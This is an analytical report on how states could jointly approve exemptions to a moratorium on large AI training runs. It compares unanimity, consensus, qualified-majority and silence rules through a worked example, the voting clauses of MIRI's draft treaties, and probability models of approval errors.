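# Consensus, qualified-majority and silence procedures for joint state approval of exemptions to an AI training moratorium

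## What it means for states to approve an exemption jointly

A moratorium on AI training is an agreement among states to halt training runs above a set size. Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers using a very large body of data, and the size of a run is usually measured by the number of calculations it takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each member state agrees to keep every developer on its territory below a set number. An exemption allows one project, or a class of projects, to exceed that number. No such moratorium is in force as of December 2026, though several published drafts contain their own decision rules. Evidence on how joint permission works in practice therefore comes from older arrangements: export controls, environmental treaties, UN sanctions and seabed mining.

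States that want a halt may still want to allow particular training runs. Safety researchers might need to train a large model to find out whether a safeguard that works on small models still works on a big one. Drug developers might want a model trained on genomes or chemical data. Many specialised scientific models need far less computation than a general-purpose chatbot and would never reach the threshold. Those that do reach it are harder to judge, because a run on protein data can use as many FLOP as a run that produces a model that is expert at hacking. Someone therefore has to review each application to establish the run's purpose.

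The simplest arrangement would let each government license its own developers, but the licensing state would then collect most of the benefit of a training run (the product, the company, perhaps a military lead), while the danger that justified the moratorium would fall on everyone. If one state interpreted the word "medical" generously, others would have reason to do the same. Joint approval gives the states that share the risk a say in the decision. However, it also requires the applicant to show its plans to governments that may host its competitors, and it allows a rival state to oppose a sound application for reasons unrelated to safety. States could instead hand the decision to an independent expert body, though they would still have to settle whether they may overrule it, and by what vote.

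### One application, from filing to decision

Suppose forty states have joined a moratorium on training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. (The case and its numbers are invented.) A public health institute in one of them wants to train a model that proposes new antibiotics, and estimates that it needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its government files the application as sponsor. The application covers the purpose, the training data, the location of the chips, the tests planned during training and who will keep the finished model. A small secretariat checks that the file is complete and sends it to all forty governments, which have ninety days to respond.

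Suppose one government writes that its experts need more time to review an exemption, because a model that designs antibiotics might also design toxins. Diplomats call this request to suspend the decision a hold, and it blocks approval without being a final refusal. A hold that expires after thirty days gives the experts time to study the model, but a state that can renew its hold indefinitely can veto the exemption without ever having to defend a refusal.

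Suppose the hold runs out and the institute's answer to the question about toxins doesn't satisfy everyone. On day 90, thirty of the forty member states send delegates, and the other ten neither attend nor send a message. Of the thirty, sixteen favour the exemption, six oppose it and eight abstain. Of the six members with large AI industries, two are in favour and four against. Whether the institute may start depends entirely on which approval rule the states use.

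| Rule | The exemption passes if | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | every state votes or declares itself in favour | Fails, 16 of 40 |
| Consensus | no state formally objects; there is no vote | Fails if even one of the six opponents objects |
| Qualified majority: two thirds of all members | 27 of 40 are in favour | Fails |
| Qualified majority: two thirds of members present | 20 of 30 are in favour | Fails |
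| Qualified majority: two thirds of members present and voting | 15 of 22 are in favour | Passes, with 16 |
| The same, plus a majority among the six states with large AI industries | 15 of 22 and 4 of 6 are in favour | Fails, 2 of 6 |
| No-objection procedure (or silence procedure) | no state objects before the deadline | Fails if even one of the six opponents objects |
| Reverse majority | fewer than 21 of 40 vote to reject | Passes, 6 votes to reject |
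| Reverse consensus | at least one state declines to reject | Passes |

People often use "consensus" and "unanimity" interchangeably. Both give every state a veto, but they treat lukewarm and absent states differently. Unanimity requires every state's active approval, while consensus requires only that no state objects. Suppose the sponsor accepts an extra inspection, and the six opponents decide to let the application through without endorsing it. Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects, hears nothing and declares the exemption adopted, with sixteen of the forty states actively supporting it. Under unanimity, the application still fails because the six have not endorsed it, and any of the ten absent states can also block it by doing nothing.

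A qualified majority is a required share of votes above one half, commonly two thirds or three quarters. The table shows that whether a vote reaches that share depends on which states are counted. Sixteen votes are 40% of all members, 53% of those present and 73% of those who voted for or against. When the rule counts all members, being absent has the same effect as voting no. When it counts only members present and voting, and treats abstainers as not voting (the usual convention), being absent has no effect. This kind of rule needs a quorum, a minimum attendance, because otherwise three friendly states could approve any exemption if no others attended. The extra majority within a group stops the many members with no AI industry from outvoting the few that have one, or the other way round.

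In practice, reverse consensus favours approval far more heavily than consensus favours rejection, although the two rules look like mirror images. All forty states would have to agree to reject the antibiotics model, and one of them is its sponsor, so approval is automatic unless the institute's own government turns against it. Under a reverse majority, rejection is a real possibility, but the opponents have to organise it. Here they would need fifteen more votes, so winning over all eight abstainers would not be enough.

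### The default outcome

Consensus and the no-objection procedure have the same result in the table, and the choice between them hardly matters when six states are determined to oppose an application. It does matter if those states never read the file. Under the no-objection procedure, the institute could then begin once the deadline passed without an objection, whereas under consensus it would have no permission until a meeting took place with the application on the agenda and the chair put the question.

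Even when the decision rule is always consensus, the default outcome, meaning what happens if the states reach no decision, determines who benefits from a veto. When a developer seeks a new exemption, the default is the ban, so a single objecting state can keep the ban in place. Suppose the institute's three-year exemption has reached the end of its term. One state can end the exemption if it lapses unless the states renew it by consensus. But if it renews automatically unless the states agree by consensus to end it, one state, most likely the sponsor, can keep it in force against the wishes of the other thirty-nine.

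How strict a consensus rule is depends on what happens when the states fail to agree. This matters most for exemptions that cover a whole class of models. If the states agree to exempt "medical models", that one decision covers training runs that nobody has designed yet. A developer might later find that a general-purpose system fits the description. If the exemption renews automatically and ending it takes consensus, the states could close that loophole only with the consent of whichever member is profiting from it.

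### How to recognise the two failures

Joint approval can fail in two opposite ways. *Paralysis* means that sound applications fail or stall because one or a few states block them. *Rubber-stamping* means that applications pass without enough scrutiny to stop an unsound one. Both definitions depend on whether an application is sound, which outsiders usually cannot observe, so they have to look for indirect evidence of either failure.

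The clearest sign of paralysis is a refusal that only a few states supported. A refusal backed by thirty of forty states may be wrong, but it is not paralysis. Delay is another sign, measured by the time from filing to decision and how much of that time is due to a hold. Some requests also lapse because the sponsor hears that one government will never agree, and then withdraws the request or lets the deadline pass. Lapsed requests do not appear in the record if the body publishes only its formal decisions. Developers who never file at all are harder still to detect, because they leave no record except perhaps their complaints.

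Rubber-stamping shows in the approval rate and, more reliably, in the depth of review. Depth can be judged by how many governments had a qualified person read the file, whether they questioned the sponsor, and whether the answers changed the permit's conditions. The most telling evidence comes later, when a training run is found to have exceeded its declared size or a model approved for antibiotics research is found to have many other capabilities. Inspectors can find such errors only if they are sent to look, so a clean record is very weak evidence of careful review when there are no inspections.

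A high approval rate alone does not show whether a body is reviewing applications carelessly or is paralysed. Two bodies could each approve 95 of 100 applications, one after its secretariat has talked sponsors out of forty weak drafts and its members have attached conditions to most of the rest, the other without anyone opening the attachments. A high rate can also hide paralysis. If everyone knows what one difficult member will refuse, sponsors file only what that member will accept, and the published record shows little disagreement. Or the approvals may arrive two years after the institute lost its funding. Low rates are just as ambiguous, since the applications may simply have been bad. Formal models avoid this problem by stipulating which applications are sound and then computing the error rate under each rule, but historians of real committees seldom know which applications were sound.

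### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The nearest thing to joint approval in current diplomacy is a much more modest set of talks between the United States and China. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman as saying that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within their trade consultations. After a summit in Washington later that month, they announced a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both official texts, which match closely except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, where Beijing uses "AI".

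Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had settled which incidents would trigger the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that both countries would first need domestic rules obliging companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling the other side. Even a working channel would fall some way short of joint approval, because each government would only be telling the other what had happened. An exemption procedure would require each to wait for the other's answer before a training run could start.

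Some of the plans for the November talks were closer to what reviewers of exemptions would need. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary published before the talks, listed a shared definition of "major risk" first among the possible agenda items. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Without some agreement on tests and on what counts as dangerous, two governments reviewing the same application could lack a common basis for discussing it.

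If the United States and China negotiated exemptions only with each other, most of the differences in the table above would disappear. When both states vote, a two-thirds majority requires both votes, so unanimity, consensus and a qualified majority all give each state a veto, and a reverse majority is the same as reverse consensus. The only thing left to negotiate would be the default outcome, which is whether a training run may go ahead when one state proposes it and the other does not reply.

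Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, as cited in UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's foreign ministry mentioned human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

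Press coverage up to early December does not establish whether the dialogue's next session took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article of 24 November, still described it as due that month. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that on 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain" through export controls. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

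## Decision rules in draft agreements to halt AI training

Two published drafts give enough legal detail to follow an exemption from application to decision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) would wipe out humanity if built with today's methods. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised version as a draft agreement, which keeps the treaty's training limits but replaces most of its voting rules.

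Both texts ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, leave runs below 10²² FLOP unrestricted and require supervision for those in between. The book's treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency with an Executive Council of fifteen states. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have permanent seats, and the member states elect the other ten from across the world's regions for two-year terms. A secretariat under a Director-General does the daily work. MIRI's draft also has an Executive Council, but its only initial members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body, also under a Director-General, does the daily work.

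| | Book's treaty | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states with one vote each; quorum of two thirds | United States and China at first |
| Run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | May start if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Exemption above 10²⁴ FLOP | Two-thirds vote of the Council | Technical body authorises; either Council member can veto |
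| Change to the FLOP limits | Council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then a majority of members present and voting decides | Technical body proposes; either Council member can veto |
| Amendment | Every state must accept; if the Council recommends the change, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days | Consensus of the Council |

The book's treaty comes with a warning that its authors are not policymakers, are not well versed in international law and guessed many of the numbers. Some of its gaps are therefore probably oversights, and negotiators could close several with a few words.

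### A medical model above the limit

The antibiotics model from the earlier example needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, thirty times the limit in both drafts, so its developer would need what both texts call a carve-out. *Article IV* of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists medical technology, safety evaluations and self-driving vehicles as candidates for carve-outs, along with "other activities" that the Director-General deems safe. The grammar leaves it unclear whether a medical model also needs the Director-General's finding. If it does, one official can stop the application before any state votes on it.

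The Council then has to approve the carve-out by a two-thirds vote, but the treaty doesn't make clear whether that means two thirds of all fifteen members or of those attending. Under the first reading, the institute always needs ten votes. Under the second, it needs only seven at a meeting of ten, the minimum for a quorum. The wording of *Article III*, which sets up the Council, supports the first reading. Its quorum clause also uses the phrase two thirds "of the Executive Council", where it can only refer to all fifteen members. Another clause in the article counts "members present and voting", so the drafters could have used that phrase for carve-outs if they had wanted the lower number.

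Six determined opponents could block the model on either reading. If everyone attends, at most nine members can vote in favour, one short of two thirds, and if the six stay away, the meeting has no quorum. The ambiguity matters when members are uninterested. Suppose five governments don't come, perhaps without having opened the file, and the other ten split seven to three in favour. The institute would then be allowed to start training on one reading but not on the other.

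No state can veto an exemption under the book's treaty. The ten elected members could approve one against the votes of all five permanent members, including the United States and China. An institute that lost by one vote could wait and apply again, because half of the elected seats come up for election every year.

Under MIRI's draft, the same application goes to the technical body, which can authorise it without a vote by any state. The United States and China, as Council members, can each veto the body's decisions, and the authorisation stands unless one of them does so. This works much like a no-objection procedure in which only two states may object, except that neither the article that creates the veto nor the one on training sets a deadline. Neither article requires a government to give reasons for its veto.

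The institute could therefore never be sure that its permission was final. China might veto the model in the first week, or after the institute had spent six months and most of its grant on training, and the two articles leave unclear whether a late veto stops a run that has already started. If China gave no reasons for its veto, the institute also wouldn't know whether changing the model would help. It might remove some of the training data if Chinese reviewers worried that the model could design toxins, but no change would help if China objected because one of its companies was developing a competing drug.

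The draft requires written approval from US and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²² FLOP, and it contains no exception for runs that already have a carve-out. Read literally, this gives each government two chances to stop the antibiotics model. It could veto the carve-out or, if the carve-out is approved, tell its inspector not to sign.

MIRI has restated the draft twice without changing who decides. Its May 2026 *Summary* describes the Council as acting by "unanimous consensus", whereas the draft requires consensus, and only for what it calls proactive decisions. The difference would matter if one government stayed silent, but the wording is probably just loose, since the summary describes itself as informal and very abbreviated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), the conference version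 published in July, omits the appendix containing the voting clauses and refers readers to the full report.

### Changing the limit instead

A developer could also proceed without an exemption if the states raised the limit itself. In the book's treaty, the 24-hour rule applies to that decision. The Council must try to reach consensus, and if it has not done so after 24 hours, a majority of members present and voting decides.

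The clause most naturally covers only the secretariat's proposals on technical definitions and safeguards, such as the FLOP limits, the size of chip clusters under monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. Although it refers to all "matters of substance", it sits under the paragraph on changes that the secretariat proposes, and its second sentence has the Council accept or reject "the changes". On this reading, it doesn't cover carve-outs, which have their own two-thirds vote. Even if the duty to seek consensus extended to carve-outs, the more specific two-thirds rule would presumably govern the vote that followed.

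The 24-hour limit stops any state from using a hold to delay a change for long. It also leaves governments very little time to consult their scientists, and the clause doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin. That matters less if the secretariat circulates its proposals weeks in advance, but the treaty doesn't require it to.

Raising the limit for everyone can take fewer votes than exempting one medical model. At a meeting of ten members, six votes can change the limit if everyone votes, and four can if four members abstain. When all ten vote, an exemption needs seven votes on the lenient reading and ten on the strict one. The secretariat would have to propose the higher limit, which is some protection. But a sponsor that couldn't get ten votes for its antibiotics model would have reason to lobby for a higher limit instead, which would also allow chatbots and hacking tools. Requiring a two-thirds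 majority to loosen a limit and a simple majority to tighten one would remove the problem.

MIRI's draft has the opposite weakness, because either government can block a tighter limit. Both drafts allow the Director-General to change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If researchers discovered a training method that made models far more capable for the same amount of computation, the Director-General might cut the limit to 10²³ FLOP. Under the book's treaty, a majority of the Council could keep the new limit. Under MIRI's draft, the old limit would return on day 31 unless both the United States and China agreed to the cut, so the government with more to gain from the new method could end the cut by withholding its approval.

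### A run of 10²³ FLOP

Suppose a university wants to train a new model from scratch using 10²³ FLOP. The run is below the limit, so it needs supervision but not an exemption. The book's treaty requires the university's government to report the run to the agency before it starts, hand over all the training code with an estimate of the FLOP, and give agency staff supervised access to the data. The agency may refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the university may begin.

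The agency can extend the 30 days any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time. The government may appeal against "excessive delays" to the Director or to the Council. The Director presumably heads the secretariat that caused the delay. The treaty doesn't define "excessive" or set a deadline for deciding an appeal. Even the first 30 days are a substantial delay for small runs. The treaty rates Nvidia's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second, so 160 of them at full speed would finish the university's run in about a week.

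Whether this rule lets runs begin unreviewed or delays them depends mainly on staffing. For example, an agency that receives forty reports a month but can properly review only ten can either let the other thirty runs begin without reading their reports or send thirty extension notices and build up a backlog. I would guess that such an agency would choose delays, because sending a notice takes almost no effort and an official who lets a dangerous run through will probably be blamed more than one who delays a harmless one. A government that wanted fewer delays could press for a smaller budget for extensions or a cap on their number.

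An agency's silence is also different evidence from silence by states. When a file goes to forty governments and none objects, each has at least had the chance to read it. In the book's treaty, the other governments never see the university's file, because the agency keeps declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. Thirty days without a response therefore show only that one office didn't reply, which may mean it found no problem or nobody looked.

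The treaty allows some amendments to pass by silence. A third of the states must support considering a proposal, and normally all states must then accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, however, it passes unless at least one state rejects it within 90 days, so a state that doesn't reply can't block it. The same procedure would apply to any change to the two-thirds rule for carve-outs, since the treaty treats changes to voting procedures as amendments.

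Under MIRI's draft, the university cannot start its run until inspectors from the United States and China are physically present at the training facility and have approved the run in writing, so silence from either country blocks it. The inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and those from either country can withhold approval or demand modifications. Unlike the 30-day rule, this guarantees that two governments have had someone on site before training begins. But it also makes every run of this size depend on relations between those two governments. If China withdrew its inspectors during a trade dispute, no university in any member state could start such a run, even in countries not involved in the dispute.

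The rules are stricter if a university wants to adapt an existing model, which is a common way to build a medical model. Both drafts ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to further train a finished model, a tenth of the limit for new models. A run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP would therefore be illegal for adapting a model, although it would be legal for training one from scratch. The carve-out clauses offer permission above 10²⁴ FLOP and a "presumption of approval" between 10²² and 10²⁴, but it is unclear whether that presumption can lift the ban on further training.

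### Stopping a run that has permission

Both drafts allow technical staff to pause a run if monitoring finds worrying capabilities. In MIRI's draft, however, a pause order is a decision of the technical body, and any Council member can veto that body's decisions. Read literally, the draft would let the United States veto a pause on an American run. It would also let the United States veto the withdrawal of a medical carve-out that its companies were using to train something else, although Chinese inspectors could still refuse to approve the next run. The drafters presumably meant the veto to be used for blocking permissions. Limiting it to decisions that loosen restrictions would make that clear.

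In the book's treaty, no single state can overrule a pause. The treaty has no specific rule for ending an exemption, so the Council's default of a simple majority would presumably apply. Ending an exemption would then be easier than granting one, since it would take eight votes rather than ten. That suits a moratorium but gives developers less security.

Under the book's treaty, a state that discovers an unauthorized training run above the limit must halt and report it, and the run may resume only with the agency's approval. The treaty doesn't specify whether the Council or the secretariat gives that approval. If the secretariat could give it alone, a developer who exceeded the limit and got caught would face an easier test than one who had applied in advance.

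### Two decision-makers or fifteen

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that no halt can work without the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to consent to changes. Speed matters because, by the estimate they cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to be cut to about a third of that within a year to keep out equally capable models. They expect that the Council might later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI development.

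However, a small Council decides faster only if its members agree. Unlike a Council of fifteen, a Council of two cannot outvote a state that objects to everything. Each new member of MIRI's Council would also have a veto, so expanding it to satisfy excluded states would make deadlock more likely. Formal models can estimate how often councils of each size approve unsound applications or reject sound ones.

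MIRI argues largely from history that the two rivals could work together. Its essay *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Athens and Sparta against Persia, or the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Germany. MIRI concedes that superintelligence is a less clear and less external threat than an invading army. The examples support the claim that rivals cooperate when they believe their survival is at stake. They are weaker evidence that rivals would cooperate on exemptions, which would require each government to let the other examine its laboratories' code and data, run after run, possibly for decades.

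The same essay describes a plausible starting point in which one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would be fatal and the other only has doubts. If each had a veto, the more worried government would decide every exemption. People who share its fears may see that as the rule's main advantage. The other government would see its medical and safety projects rejected one after another because of a judgment it didn't share, and it could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice.

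The two governments might also trade approvals. Both have large AI industries, so each could approve the other's doubtful projects in return for the same favour. Other member states could do little to stop this, because MIRI's draft lets the Council invite them to its deliberations and show them sensitive information but gives them no vote. The book's treaty makes such a bargain harder, because the United States and China would need at least five more votes even on the lenient reading of two thirds.

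That protection may drive away the treaty's most important members. Washington and Beijing seem very unlikely to let a vote of other governments decide whether a rival may train a model thirty times over the limit. Even a procedure that gives both of them a veto is far beyond their current dialogue. MIRI envisages that the two governments would first exchange information and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits.

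### Votes in proportion to investment

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a third way of distributing votes. Member states would ban the training of frontier models everywhere except in one shared project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would in effect be a permanent exemption from a moratorium, and its members would vote on how to use it.

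Each state's votes would match its share of the investment. The United States would hold 52%. The eight other founding members (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them. Countries that agree to stop training frontier models would receive 10%, and other states, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of the nine).

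Forethought defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join, and the stricter rule for major decisions as a check on American power. The other members could not pass anything without the United States, since together they would have only 48% of the votes. To pass a major decision with only the founders' support, the United States would need all eight of the others, because its 52% and their 15% add up to 67%, just over two thirds.

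The strength of the check again depends on which votes count. Companies and individuals could own shares but not vote. If they bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the American share would rise from 52% to about 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The only remaining restraint would be the need for five other founders to agree. Forethought's examples of major decisions are the goals that developers give the models, the release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. If permission to train a model outside the project counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could grant it to an American company over the objections of every other member.

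## What formal models predict about each rule

The two drafts would submit an exemption to either fifteen states or two. A simple probability calculation shows how much that choice matters, and how much depends on whether anyone reads the file. The numbers below are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and don't estimate how any real government behaves.

Suppose every application is either safe or unsafe, and each state forms its opinion without consulting the others. Each state's experts favour a safe application with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3.

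If all n states must agree, and each independently favours an application with probability p, the application passes with probability pⁿ. Suppose p is 0.9 for a safe application and 0.3 for an unsafe one. With two states, the safe application passes with probability 81% and the unsafe one with probability 9%. With fifteen states, these fall to 20.6% and about one in 70 million, so unanimity blocks almost every unsafe application but also about four fifths of the safe ones.

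If k votes out of n are enough, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of each winning total:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j states out of n. If approval requires ten votes out of fifteen, the strict reading of two thirds in the book's treaty, 99.8% of safe applications and 0.4% of unsafe ones pass. Most of the gain in safe approvals comes from allowing the first few mistaken opponents. Safe applications pass 54.9% of the time if the rule allows one opponent, 81.6% with two and 94.4% with three.

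Under a no-objection procedure, a state has to read the file before it can object. If it reads with probability r and objects only when it has read the file and opposes the application, then

P(pass) = [1 − r(1 − p)]ⁿ

With r = 0.2, the formula gives 0.98¹⁵, or 73.9%, for safe applications and 0.86¹⁵, or 10.4%, for unsafe ones. When every state reads every file, r = 1 and the formula reduces to pⁿ, the same as under consensus.

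| Rule for fifteen states | Safe applications that pass | Unsafe applications that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All must agree, all read | 20.6% | About 1 in 70 million |
| Ten must agree, all read | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Ten must agree, one in five reads, the rest abstain | About 1 in 23,000 | Practically none |
| No-objection, all read | 20.6% | About 1 in 70 million |
| No-objection, half read | 46.3% | 0.2% |
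| No-objection, one in five reads | 73.9% | 10.4% |
| Reverse majority (eight must reject), all read | Over 99.9% | 5.0% |
| Reverse majority, one in five reads | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A state that doesn't read the file is in effect voting for the default outcome. When only one state in five reads it, a two-thirds rule that counts all members approves almost nothing, and a reverse majority approves almost everything. The no-objection procedure falls in between. If the share of readers rises from a fifth to a half, unsafe approvals under this procedure nearly vanish, but more than half of the safe applications fail because at least one reader objects by mistake.

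### Blocs and rivals

Governments don't judge independently, because allies share intelligence and several may rely on the same laboratory's tests. Suppose the fifteen states form three blocs of five, and each bloc adopts a single opinion that is only as accurate as a single state's was before. Unanimity now passes 72.9% of safe applications and 2.7% of unsafe ones. The two-thirds rule requires ten votes, which two blocs can now supply, so it passes 97.2% of safe applications and 21.6% of unsafe ones. It passed only 0.4% of unsafe applications when the states judged independently.

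This can reverse the choice between the two rules. Suppose one application in ten is unsafe. With fifteen states voting independently, unanimity does less expected harm than the two-thirds rule only if approving an unsafe application is about 2,000 times as bad as refusing a safe one. With three blocs, the ratio only has to be about twelve. Anyone who believes, as MIRI does, that the wrong training run could kill everybody will put the ratio far above both figures. For people who expect serious but recoverable accidents, the better rule could depend on how many independent opinions there are.

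Rivalry has the opposite effect, because states may oppose safe applications to gain an advantage. If one state objects to everything, nothing passes under unanimity, consensus or a no-objection procedure. Under the two-thirds rule, the other fourteen states still approve 99.1% of safe applications. Three permanent objectors reduce that to 88.9%, and five reduce it to 34.9%. Under unanimity, even a 5% chance that each state will oppose a given application purely for advantage cuts the share of safe applications that pass from 20.6% to 9.5%.

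A sponsor might also buy or pressure the votes it needs. *When Consensus Acquits*, an analysis of collective verdicts, considers panels of judges that somebody may have captured. An honest panel and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when they are unanimous, so some dissent suggests that the panel has not been captured. If members are known to trade favours, an exemption that passes by twelve votes to three might therefore be more reassuring than one that passes fifteen to none.

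### What agreement costs

The calculations so far ignore the effort of reaching a decision. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of a 1962 book by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (available on Econlib), includes it. They ask which rule a rational person would choose before knowing which decisions will come up, and they count two costs. *External costs* are the harm a person expects from decisions that others make against his interests. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because anyone can block a decision that would hurt him. *Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of getting agreement. These rise with the number who must agree, very steeply near unanimity.

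If C(k) is the external cost when k members must agree and D(k) is the decision-making cost, the best rule is the k that minimizes C(k) + D(k). A simple majority has no special status, and the best k varies with the kind of decision. The Econlib chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* points out that if reaching agreement cost nothing, unanimity would always be the best rule.

A zoning variance, one of Buchanan and Tullock's examples, is very close to an exemption. It lets an owner use land in a way that the local plan forbids, and some towns require the consent of nearly all the neighbours. Buchanan and Tullock think this requirement makes sense when one decision could severely harm an individual. A state that fears a catastrophe from its neighbour's training run is in a similar position, and would rationally insist on something close to a veto.

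Decision-making costs rise steeply near unanimity because of hold-up. When a project needs everyone's consent, each participant can block it, and so can demand nearly the whole value of the project in return for agreeing. Suppose the sponsor of the antibiotics model needs all fourteen other governments. One asks for free licences, another for jobs for its scientists, and a third for lower tariffs on its steel. They might all agree that the model is safe. The sponsor might be able to meet any one of these demands, but it can't meet fourteen, and the most stubborn government gets the best terms. If the sponsor needs only nine of the fourteen, it can turn down a government that asks for too much and approach another.

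Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, also from the book, describes a zoning rule that reduces hold-up without resorting to majority voting. Under the "20 per cent protest rule", a variance is granted unless a fifth of the nearby owners object. A stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse some compensation, because he may not find enough others to join him in objecting.

For fifteen states, this would require three objections to block an application. If every state read the file, 81.6% of safe applications would pass, as would about one unsafe application in 115,000 (105 · 0.3¹³ · 0.7² + 15 · 0.3¹⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3¹⁵, or 0.0000087). If each state had only a one-in-five chance of reading it, 99.7% of safe applications and 64.8% of unsafe ones would pass. A protest rule therefore prevents a lone holdout from blocking an application, but far more states must read the file to catch unsafe applications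 than under a rule where one objection is enough.

Buchanan and Tullock also argue that splitting a large decision into a series of small ones reduces bargaining, because less is at stake in each one. The states could approve the antibiotics run in stages, with tests after each. But this would give them more chances to veto it, and by the later stages the institute would have spent most of its grant and would give up the most to avoid a refusal.

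Buchanan and Tullock's theory assumes that people don't know which side of future decisions they will be on, and that no permanent coalitions exist. But the United States and China each know that they will apply for exemptions and that their main rival will review them. Buchanan and Tullock recognise that members of divided groups, who distrust each other, will accept nothing weaker than near-unanimity and also find it hardest to agree. They advise such groups to decide fewer things collectively. In a moratorium, that could mean writing a few narrow exemptions into the treaty and leaving little to vote on afterwards, though negotiators can't anticipate every use of a model in advance.

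### Why a state with doubts might approve

Unanimity may protect less against unsafe approvals than it seems to. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that when jurors vote strategically, requiring unanimity can lead to more wrongful convictions, and that the chance of one may even rise with the size of the jury. An exemption corresponds to a conviction here, since both need everyone's agreement to change the default.

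Their reasoning carries over to the fifteen states. This example assumes that all of them want the same thing, that safe and unsafe applications are equally common and that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. One state's experts have found a problem with the antibiotics model. Under unanimity, its vote changes the result only if the other fourteen all approve. If those fourteen are voting honestly, they all have favourable opinions, which is 3¹⁴ (about 4.8 million) times as likely for a safe application as for an unsafe one. The state's own unfavourable opinion is only seven times as likely for an unsafe application as for a safe one. So when its vote matters, the odds are about 683,000 to 1 that its experts are wrong, and it should approve.

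Every other doubtful state can reason the same way, and if they all approved regardless, approvals would carry no information. The equilibrium is a mixture. Let s be the probability that a state approves despite its doubts. It is indifferent between approving and refusing when

(0.9 + 0.1s) / (0.3 + 0.7s) = 7^(1/14)

which gives s = 0.79. Doubtful states approve about four times out of five. Safe applications now pass 72.5% of the time and unsafe ones 9.0%. Under the two-thirds rule, voting honestly remains the best strategy. A vote there matters only when nine of the other states are in favour and five against, which is nearly balanced evidence, so each state does best to follow its own experts. Unsafe applications pass 0.4% of the time. Raising the requirement from ten votes to fifteen has made unsafe approvals about 25 times as common.

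These results for strategic unanimity are almost the same as those for a no-objection procedure in which one state in five reads the file (73.9% and 10.4%). Under strategic unanimity, states suppress about four fifths of the problems their experts find, whereas under the no-objection procedure four in five states never look for problems.

In the example, unsafe applications pass under unanimity 4.0% of the time with three strategic states, 6.4% with five and 9.0% with fifteen, and the rate approaches 10.3% as the group grows. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the persistence of this risk the "Jury Paradox". Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under any fixed voting share short of unanimity, mistakes disappear as the jury grows.

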